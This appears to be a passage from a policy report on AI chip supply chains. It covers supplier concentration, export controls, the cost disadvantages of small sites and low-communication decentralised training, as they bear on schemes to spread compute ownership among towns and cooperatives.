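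Packaging joins the processor and the memory. In TSMC's method, CoWoS, they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that holds the dense wiring between them. Finally, manufacturers such as Foxconn build the packaged chips into servers. Buyers have more suppliers to choose from at this step than at any earlier one.

| Step | Leading companies and shares |
|---|---|
| Design (compute shipped, late 2025) | Nvidia 65.5%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% |
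| EUV lithography | ASML 100% |
| Fabrication (all contract chipmaking, Q2 2026) | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% |
| High-bandwidth memory (revenue, Q2 2026) | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% |
| Packaging of leading AI chips | TSMC, nearly all |
| AI servers | Foxconn about 40% by its own estimate, then Quanta, Dell, Supermicro and others |

The bottleneck in chip production keeps changing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging limited production in late 2024 and memory limited it in 2025. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reports that by December 2026 Broadcom, which helps other companies design chips, was also short of optical parts and circuit boards. A government that paid for more of one component might therefore not get more chips.

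### Who gets served first

Separate owners are useful because nobody can easily stop them all at once, and a shared supplier removes much of that protection. Suppose each of a thousand towns had its own supplier and a 5% chance of losing it in a given year. About 50 towns would lose theirs, and the chance of 200 losing theirs in the same year would be practically zero. If all the towns shared one supplier, there would be a 5% chance that all thousand lost it.

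Large buyers have already reserved much of the supply. 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, report that 14 long-term contracts, backed by deposits, cover more than half of SK hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting orders under negotiation, the company considers its memory effectively sold out through 2029, and customers want more than twice what it can supply. Some customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines in them, according to Epoch AI. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that Nvidia has secured about half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output for 2026.

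TSMC still takes orders first come, first served, but it now plans to check whether customers can pay and whether they have defaulted before, according to *Noticias de #semiconductores de la semana 47/2026* (Garcia Garcia, 2026). A cooperative with no credit history would probably do badly on this check. It would normally buy finished servers rather than order from TSMC, but its server maker depends on the same queue.

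The supplier also has a lot of freedom to set prices. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. Large memory buyers have some protection from rising prices because long-term contracts cap the price of about half of all purchases of DRAM, the main kind of computer memory (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). Small buyers without such contracts don't have this protection.

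Chip owners still depend on the designer for software after the sale. Most AI programs that run on Nvidia chips use its CUDA software, and the 2025 version dropped support for the V100, a chip from 2017. Eight years of support is fairly generous, but Nvidia could end it without the owners' agreement.

Small buyers sometimes get good treatment. Nvidia has helped newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave grow, and it has a commercial reason to, because Google and Amazon design rival chips. A thousand eight-chip town servers would also be easy to supply, since they amount to 20,000 H100-equivalents, about what Nvidia shipped every 15 hours at the end of 2025. But owners who get chips because Nvidia wants a counterweight to Google could lose their supply if Nvidia's interests change.

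A chip glut would weaken the suppliers' bargaining position. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* reports growing questions about whether there will be one in 2027. A scheme with cash in hand should be ready to buy if it comes, because a small order would then matter more to the seller.

### Stopping sales and switching off chips

If a supplier only stops selling chips, owners have years to respond, as Switzerland would with Alps. If the supplier could disable chips it had already delivered, owners might have no time at all, and the chips would be close to useless as a check on whoever could switch them off remotely.

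The US government has often stopped sales. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In December 2024 it extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers that month before the new rules closed the market.

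Friendly countries have reason to worry too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited most countries, including Switzerland and Poland, to about 50,000 H100s each over the following years. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s would not have counted toward the limit. A town buying one server would therefore have been exempt, but a joint order from a thousand Polish towns would have used 40% of Poland's quota. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

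The US government also controls who gets chips first. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that companies seeking a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 to China must show that the sale won't reduce the capacity available to American customers. In November 2026, Garcia Garcia reported that the US had further tightened its AI export controls.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require location checks on chips subject to export controls. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. This could show that a chip registered in Frankfurt was not in Shanghai, but it would not identify who was using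 the chip.

A location check alone doesn't disable a chip, but it would act as an off switch if the chip needed regular approval to keep working. After Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the H20, a chip it made for China, the company wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them. Remote disabling is feasible for other equipment, though. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could disable its most advanced machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan.

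Owners can do a partial check themselves by disconnecting a server from the internet for a month, restarting it several times and seeing whether everything still works, including any software that needs a licence. This test would catch a chip that needs regular approval, but not a hidden command that someone might send later. Owners should also keep their own copies of drivers and model weights.

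### A second supply chain in China

Export controls have pushed China to make more of its own chips. Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, and Chinese companies supplied 41% of their home market, according to IDC figures reported by Tom's Hardware. But Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's. In the last quarter of 2025, Huawei shipped the equivalent of 132,000 H100 chips, while Nvidia shipped the equivalent of 2.96 million, according to Voronoi.

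The Chinese developer DeepSeek has found Huawei's chips more useful for inference than for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on them and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training, while using Huawei's for inference. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models.

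Chips from a second supply chain can therefore run a real service, which is most of what a town needs. But China built its supply chain with heavy state support and a huge home market, and using those chips still takes extra power and money, as the Horinger campus shows. Other countries can't rely on this supply while Huawei's export plans are on hold.

### Three years without deliveries

Suppose a group of owners has 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the compute sold by the end of 2025, and its supplier stops selling it chips and spare parts but doesn't interfere with the chips it already has. In the table, 5% of the group's remaining chips fail permanently each year, while the world's total compute doubles. Each H100-equivalent serves eight office workers, as in the earlier town example. The last column shows how long the group would need to train a leading model if all its chips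 could work as one cluster at 40% of peak speed. The first leading model needs as much training compute as Grok 4, and the requirement grows fivefold each year.

| Years after the cut-off | Working fleet (H100-equivalents) | Share of world compute | Office workers served | Time to train a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 million | 10% | 16.0 million | 7 days |
| 1 | 1.90 million | 4.8% | 15.2 million | 38 days |
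| 2 | 1.81 million | 2.3% | 14.4 million | 200 days |
| 3 | 1.71 million | 1.1% | 13.7 million | 2.9 years |

The group could still do most of its everyday work after three years. It could also run new open-weight models if they fit in the chips' memory and the software still supports them. Old chips stay useful. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that research papers will mention Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, about as often in 2026 as in 2025.

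However, the group would lose almost all its power to hurt anyone by withholding its compute, mainly because everyone else keeps buying chips. Even if no chips failed, the group's share would still fall to 1.25%. If the world's total grew by only 30% a year, the share would be 3.9% after three years.

If a blockade or earthquake stopped TSMC's factories, nobody could buy many new chips, so the group's share would stay near 10%, and its leverage would probably grow as compute became scarcer. Owners of a dispersed fleet should therefore worry more about a supplier that refuses to sell to them in particular than about one that can't supply anyone.

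### Remedies and what they cost

The times and costs below are rough, and the prices assume the $300,000 town server described earlier.

| Remedy | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spare chips | Bought with the first order | About 17% more hardware for three years of failures |
| Pooled purchasing | 6–12 months, plus delivery | $300 million for a thousand servers |
| Reserved allocation | 1–3 years to pass a law | About $9 billion a year to buy 5% of Nvidia's output |
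| A second chip design | 3–12 months to adapt and test software | Engineers' time and some duplicate equipment |
| Older manufacturing processes | 2–4 years | Several hundred million dollars for a new design, and higher power bills |
| Public fab | 4–7 years | $17 billion or more |

Spares are the simplest protection for everyday services, although they don't stop the owner's share of world compute from falling.

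Pooled purchasing helps with contracts, credit and technical advice, but it wouldn't give buyers much bargaining power with Nvidia. An order of $300 million is less than 0.3% of the data-centre revenue Nvidia reported for a single quarter. Even a very large pool can be left waiting. The EU bought COVID-19 vaccines jointly for 27 countries, yet AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021 instead of the 120 million in its contract.

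A law reserving 5% of Nvidia's output for towns, cooperatives and public bodies would do more. At the late-2025 production rate, that is about 590,000 H100-equivalents a year. The reserve would grow with production, so these buyers would not fall behind as they do in the table above. But only a government with authority over Nvidia, mainly the US government, could enforce the law. Officials could also decide who qualifies, so the law would need to define eligible buyers narrowly and let the courts hear complaints.

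Large developers already spread their orders across chip designers. Air Street Press counts 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems in OpenAI's disclosed contracts and 16 gigawatts of systems built on AMD and Broadcom chips. A town can do the same on a small scale because the free program vLLM runs on both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. That protects the town if Nvidia raises prices or refuses to sell, but not if TSMC stops production, because TSMC makes both companies' chips. Samsung and Intel are possible alternatives, and both had 2-nanometre chips on the market before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But engineers would have to rework a chip's design before Samsung or Intel could make it.

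More factories could make the chips if they were designed for older processes. The A100 uses TSMC's 7-nanometre process, two generations behind the newest AI chips, and it takes about 3.2 A100s, using 1.8 times the power, to match one H100. That might be acceptable for running inference for a town. But a chip like the A100 still needs HBM and advanced packaging, and TrendForce finds that some older production lines are also filling up. Chips with ordinary graphics memory would avoid the worst shortages but generate answers more slowly.

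A public fab, or chip factory, would take longest. TSMC already knew how to make the chips when it announced its first Arizona factory in 2020, but volume production there didn't begin until late 2024. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state backing, started in 2022 and aims for mass production in 2027. Fabs are also expensive. Enki AI's *AI Supply Chain Meltdown 2026*, citing Reuters, puts TSMC's planned 3-nanometre factory in Japan at $17 billion.

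A new fab would also have to wait for machines. ASML had planned to expand its capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028, but now expects demand to exceed that (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). Some of its customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030 (trend.at, 2026, *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal*). A public fab without its own memory and packaging would still depend on SK hynix, Samsung, Micron and TSMC.

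For the next few years, owners who mainly want to keep their own services running will probably get the best value from spares and a second chip design. Owners who want leverage need a reserved allocation or something equally large.

### The case for keeping the supply chain narrow

Some people see the small number of suppliers as an advantage. Girish Sastry and colleagues counted it among the features that make compute governable. If governments agreed to limit dangerous AI training, they could enforce the limit far more easily by supervising a few factories than by searching for machines in thousands of buildings. The HBM controls show how quickly such a rule can work. But people can evade such rules, as the smuggling of chips into China shows.

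A narrow supply chain could even help distribute ownership. A law that reserved 5% of production would be hard to enforce against fifty chipmakers in thirty countries, but one regulator could audit Nvidia's deliveries.

Whoever controls the factories can use the same power to punish owners who resist. Control of the supply chain is divided to some extent, because ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three HBM makers are South Korean and Nvidia is American. Each government could in principle object if another misused its position, but in practice they are far from equal. The Netherlands has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, largely under US pressure. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have not yet used their parts of the supply chain to make the United States back down. China has done so with rare earths, which chipmaking depends on. After China restricted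 rare earth exports in 2025, the United States agreed to several concessions, and that November it suspended a rule that had extended its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

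## Competing with the cost advantages of very large sites

Owners who manage to buy chips still face competitors with much lower costs. The town in the earlier example spends $195,000 a year on work that DeepSeek's own service would do for about $8,600. A gap that wide will tempt owners to hand their machines to a large operator or not to replace them when they wear out, so how long ownership stays distributed depends partly on how much of the gap small owners can close.

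### Why a large operator's answers cost less

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. At $2 an hour for an H100, the final training run for a model like Grok 4 costs about $700 million, which is $7 per user with 100 million users and $7,000 per user with 100,000. Anyone who has the model can benefit from this large economy of scale, whatever the size of their site. A town that downloads an open-weight model pays none of the training cost, though this option depends on someone continuing to release such models.

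Most of the town's extra cost comes from leaving its server idle. The server runs at half capacity for eight hours on working days, so it does about 12% of the work it could do in a year. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy assume 70% in their financial model of a commercial data centre. The town also pays for part of an engineer's time to look after one machine, when the same person could probably look after ten.

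| Arrangement | Cost per request |
|---|---|
| One town with one server | 11.7 cents |
| Ten servers sharing the engineer | 6.3 cents |
| The same ten servers, 70% busy day and night | 1.1 cents |
| DeepSeek's own service | 0.5 cents |

Ten neighbouring towns could share an engineer fairly easily, but keeping their servers busy would be harder because the towns' offices open and close at about the same time. The towns could run long jobs at night, share servers with towns in other time zones, or sell spare capacity. Buyers of that capacity would have to accept interruptions, since the towns would need all their servers if a supplier cut them off.

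A large operator can also process more requests together. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve a whole batch of requests. A service with millions of users nearly always has enough requests waiting to fill a batch.

Fast links between chips help too. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack connects 72 chips closely enough to work almost as one machine. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, prices a rack at about $4 million, or $56,000 per chip, compared with about $37,500 per chip in the town's server. The higher price pays for newer chips as well as the links. The links let each chip handle more requests when the model is very large. Training a leading model takes fast links among many thousands of chips, although researchers are looking for ways to train with less communication between them.

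Large companies can usually borrow more cheaply. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that the hyperscalers have investment-grade credit ratings, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no public rating and in effect use the hyperscalers' credit by renting their machines. Cheap credit matters less for chips than for buildings. An owner who borrows at 10% instead of 5% pays 12% more a year on a four-year loan for chips, but 46% more on a 20-year loan for a building. A town with a good credit rating might borrow more cheaply than a frontier developer, though a new cooperative probably couldn't.

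Large buyers may also get discounts. Chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of a site's cost, so a 10% discount on them would cut the total by about 7%. That is small compared with the savings from keeping machines busy. Suppliers serving large buyers first is a greater danger for small owners.

### Does a bigger site cost less per watt?

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the buildings and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. The estimate for one gigawatt is about $41 billion. Both come to $41 per watt, which seems to suggest that a site five times as large is no cheaper per watt.

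But the constant cost per watt looks like an assumption. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft multiplies a building cost of $11 million per megawatt by the size of the campus, then scales the campus up to estimate the cost of 200 gigawatts. This method would give the same cost per watt at every size, even if larger sites cost less per watt to build.

Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana gives no sign that construction gets cheaper with size, though a single site is only a rough test. Hyperion will have about two gigawatts of capacity and cost around $30 billion for the buildings, power and cooling, excluding the chips. That is $15 per watt, compared with $13 for the same items in the 200-megawatt estimate.

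If the cost per watt is about the same at smaller sizes, a region could build a 20-megawatt site for around $820 million. To compete with larger sites, it would still have to keep the machines busy, borrow cheaply and build quickly. The cost per watt is probably higher for very small sites. A GB300 rack draws about 142 kilowatts, while older data centres often allowed only 5 to 10 kilowatts per rack, so a town might have to install new wiring and liquid cooling to run one.

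### The cost of building slowly

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy modelled a 100-megawatt data centre, worth about $10 billion over its life, in ten countries. In the United States, opening a year late would cost the owner $543 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled and $338 million if the owner lost typical state tax incentives. Delay is expensive because the site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. The owner loses much less than a year's revenue, since most of it still arrives later.

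The revenue figure works out to about $10 an hour per chip, more than twice the $4.25 that SemiAnalysis gave for renting the slightly newer B300. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that power costs matter more when data centres are less profitable. If rental prices fell far enough, doubling the electricity price could cost more than a year's delay would.

Building takes much longer in some countries than in others. In the model, the time from approval to first operation is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Connecting to the grid is usually the biggest problem, and large transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America. The EU's gigafactories will face these obstacles on top of their slow start. In June 2025, when OpenAI's Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips, the European Commission was collecting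 expressions of interest. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, and the Commission had not issued its formal call for proposals.

Very small sites may avoid most of the wait. Ten of the town's servers draw about 190 kilowatts with cooling, which many public buildings could supply after some electrical work. A thousand such sites would use 190 megawatts in total, without any of them needing a large grid connection.

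Delay also hurts owners who want leverage, because their share of the world's AI compute shrinks as the total grows. Epoch AI estimates that the total roughly tripled in 2025. If it tripled again, a site that opened a year late with the same hardware would have a third of the share it would have had on time.

### How fast the leaders' share could grow

Epoch AI illustrates how quickly compute could become more concentrated. Suppose two developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Their share would then grow by a third each year, reaching 27% after one year, 36% after two, 40% after about two and a half, and more than 80% within five.

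The growth rates are based on recent experience. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and Anthropic's probably grew faster. Revenue pays for much of this growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Cheaper construction for small owners would do little to slow the two companies' growth in compute. That growth also wouldn't appear in the ownership shares, because both companies rent most of their hardware.

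The result depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If the developers' compute grew only 10% faster than the total, their share would take more than seven years to double. Eventually their compute could grow no faster than the total, since they can't use more than all of it. Epoch AI calculates that after that, quadrupling their compute every year would require the world to more than double its spending annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. But a slowdown at that point would come too late to help a dispersal scheme, because the developers would already be using most of the compute.

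### The argument that "meek" models will catch up

A large share of compute matters less if extra compute improves models very little. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers on small budgets will eventually make models nearly as good as the leaders'. If they are right, a dispersal scheme could fall far behind in hardware and still succeed.

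Their argument uses "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. They take this relationship between loss and training compute C, measured in operations, from earlier research:

Loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, which reflects how unpredictable the text is. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by less.

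Gundlach and colleagues then compare a leader with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000 on a training run. Both benefit from better hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make each operation 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also starts at $1,000 but spends about 3.6 times as much each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. The formula gives these gaps:

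| Years from start | Leader's spending on a run | Meek developer's spending | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | $1,000 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | $1,000 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | $1,000 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's spending keeps multiplying. The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about ten years.

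A second version of the model, which covers running AI systems, is more encouraging for a town. Gundlach and colleagues assume that inference gets nine times cheaper each year, so a user with a fixed budget can run a system nine times larger. Eventually the user can afford to run the largest system that exists, though someone still has to train it and make it available.

### What has happened since

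Developers have trained capable models with relatively little computation. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 86 times as much six months earlier, although it calls that figure speculative. The two models score almost the same on Epoch AI's general capability index, with 148 for Kimi and 147 for Grok.

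Several leading Chinese open-weight models each took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, so comparing them is close to a test of a fixed compute budget. In May 2025, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored five points below OpenAI's o3. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 scored six points below GPT-5.2 Pro. The Chinese developers had kept pace with nearly constant training compute, but they had not caught up. The scores are uncertain by several points, and the compute figures leave out experiments and any help from copying other models' answers.

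Wider comparisons don't show the gap closing either. Epoch AI earlier put the average lag of open-weight models at three months and seven points on its index, but found a lag of four months and eight points for the first months of 2026. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, while Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025. These comparisons give the theory little support so far, though they are imperfect tests because many open-weight developers are increasing their budgets too.

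The gap between open-weight and closed models has nearly closed on some tests. On a set of four benchmarks, SemiAnalysis gave Llama 2 a score of 40 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 76, both 2023 models. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94 on a similar measure, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, explains why the results differ. It proves that the gap must eventually vanish on any measure with an upper limit, such as an exam marked out of 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually lasts unless performance grows extremely slowly with compute.

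The length of task that a model can complete is one such measure. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%. They would score almost the same on an exam with one step per question. But if every step must succeed, the first has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and the second has the same chance on a task ten times as long, about 690 steps.

Competition can also reward a small lead. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap phone can now beat any human at chess, so more computing power adds nothing against a human opponent, though it still helps against another chess program. Similarly, a town's permit office gains nothing from computing power beyond what its work requires, but more power can help the town defend its network against other AI systems. Gundlach and colleagues also say their conclusion might not hold when models compete directly.

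*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of the performance of the leading models to training compute, based on a study of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold, but building a leading model still takes enormous amounts of hardware.

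Interconnects suggests that large developers could also train directly on feedback from their users, an advantage that the meek-models calculation leaves out. A town with 160 staff would produce very little such feedback.

The amount of hardware each owner has would matter even if every model were equally good. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. An owner who can run ten thousand agents has a large advantage over one who can run only a hundred, even if both use the same model. The meek-models argument is therefore a good reason to shift spending from training to inference, but it doesn't remove the concern about who has the chips.

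### The smallest viable sites

The minimum useful size of a site depends on what its owner wants to do. The inference costs below cover only the servers. The training costs use Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $41 per watt, which includes the building and power supply.

| Purpose | Smallest site | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one office of 160 people working | One eight-chip server | 19 kilowatts | $300,000 |
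| Run large open-weight models at a competitive cost | Ten eight-chip servers | 190 kilowatts | $3 million |
| Train a model like Kimi K2.5 in five months | Six 72-chip racks | 1 megawatt | $42 million |
| Train a leading model of late 2026 in four to five months | One very large campus | 1 gigawatt | $41 billion |

For inference, ten servers is a reasonable minimum. That is enough to spread the cost of an engineer and to run five copies of a model as large as Kimi K3, which needs two servers of this type. If the owners can keep the servers busy, each request costs about twice what DeepSeek charges, and many towns might pay that for independence. The owners should split the servers between two buildings so that one fire or power failure doesn't shut them all down.

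The six racks would cover only the final training run. A developer would also need data, skilled researchers, and several times as much computing for experiments. A large city or a group of universities could still afford such a site, even at $200 million, and it would give them some protection if companies stopped releasing open-weight models.

The gigawatt figure is much less certain because it assumes that training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy already describe 100 megawatts as too small for frontier training, and the largest existing site, Colossus 2, has more computing power than the gigawatt campus in the table would. If the fivefold growth continued and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, a site that could train a leading model in the same time would cost nearly four times as much a year later, or around $160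 billion.

Few public owners could pay for a gigawatt campus alone. Ten regions with 100 megawatts each would together have as much hardware, but to train a leading model they would have to split the training run across ten distant sites.

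## Training one model on scattered machines

Splitting one training run across distant sites is difficult because ordinary methods are designed for chips that are all close together. Newer methods need far less communication, and several groups have used them to train models over the internet, though on a much smaller scale than leading developers use.

### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

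In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on a different share of the text. At every step, each group calculates an adjustment to each parameter. The groups average these adjustments, called gradients, and apply the result, which keeps their copies identical. No group can start the next step until they have all finished exchanging gradients.

For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, one set of adjustments takes up 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit link. If each step covers 16 million tokens, a run on 15 trillion tokens needs about 940,000 steps. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could do the arithmetic for each step in under two seconds, but sending the adjustments over the one-gigabit link after every step would take 33 years in total. Data centres avoid this delay by using many links at once,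 each carrying tens of gigabytes a second between servers.

Failures are another reason to keep the chips in one building, because one broken machine holds up all the others. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Machines that belong to many people would drop out far more often.

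### How low-communication training works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps between exchanges. One round works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for, say, 500 steps.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round, and sends that difference as one combined update.
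4. A server, or the sites together, average the updates.
5. An outer rule uses the average to change the shared model, and every site copies the result.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00, and four sites finish with 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. On average they lowered it by 0.09, so plain averaging would set it to 0.91. DiLoCo's outer rule adds momentum, so it lowers the parameter further if earlier rounds also lowered it. Douillard and colleagues found that this rule worked better than plain averaging.

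Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold. In the example above, the time spent sending data falls from 33 years to 24 days. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) points out that each exchange is still as large as in ordinary training. So developers also compress the updates, or send them in pieces while training continues.

DiLoCo lost little or no quality in the first experiments. With eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training on the same amount of data and compute. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. But the largest model Douillard and colleagues tried had just 400 million parameters.

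Splitting training across more sites increases the compute needed to match a single cluster. Drawing on *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that eight sites need 1.5 times as much compute, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much. By the same rule, ten regions with 100 megawatts each would need about 1.6 times as much, so a model that takes a gigawatt campus four to five months to train would take them about seven. If the rule holds for models that large, the delay would be tolerable for regions that want their own model.

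### One company's sites or many people's machines

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, many independent contributors supply the machines without central coordination. A dispersal scheme needs something close to decentralised training, while distributed training mainly helps companies that already have several large sites.

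Large companies have been quick to adopt distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. Google has also adapted DiLoCo to handle chip failures. In simulations reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), failures limited a single synchronised run on 2.4 million chips to using 40% of its capacity for useful work. Splitting the run into 16 loosely connected parts raised this to 86%.

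Kryś and colleagues expect hyperscalers to keep their lead because they can copy any decentralised technique that works better than their own. Low-communication training lets small owners combine their hardware, but it doesn't reduce the amount of hardware a leading model needs.

### The largest decentralised runs

The table lists the main runs up to late 2026. The operation counts for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates that assume the usual six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

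| Run | Parameters | Operations | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved servers at once | 33% on MMLU |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants | 24% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, about 17 at once | 67% on MMLU |
| Pluralis-8B (June 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 | 330 outside machines, about 60 at once | Loss slightly above that of a data-centre run |

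*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these. Anyone with at least eight B200 chips could join, and the town server in earlier examples has eight. Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The model did about as well on MMLU as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. It needed a little over half as much compute, although differences in the training data could explain that.

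A town that wanted to join such a run might need a very fast connection. Each participant's update was about 2 gigabytes after compression, and every participant downloaded all the others. Lidin and colleagues report a download limit of 500 megabits a second, but downloading the other 19 updates at that speed would take ten minutes, so the real connections were probably faster. With a thousand towns, each would have to download about 2 terabytes a round unless someone merged the updates first.

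Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which came out eight months earlier. If leading training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they used about 3,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B by March 2026 and 10,000 times as much by December. Even Kimi K2.5 took about 12 times as much as Covenant-72B.

The gap is due more to how little hardware people contributed than to the training method. If each participant brought the minimum, about 135 chips were working on Covenant-72B at any time, less than half the number in Empire AI's Beta machine. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but doubts that decentralised projects will gather enough compute this decade. It found that these projects' training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch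 AI gave for the largest runs in December 2025, so growth appears to have slowed since then.

Scattered machines may be more useful after the main training run, when a model practises on problems and learns from its best answers. Generating the answers is inference, which needs little communication between machines. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used this approach for INTELLECT-2, and the machines generating answers did four times as much computing as those updating the model. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, for reasons that remain unclear.

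### Splitting a model between participants

With DiLoCo, every site must hold the whole model and the optimiser's records, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per parameter. The town's server has roughly 1.5 terabytes of chip memory, so it could train a model with up to about 90 billion parameters without moving data elsewhere. A home computer could train only a very small model.

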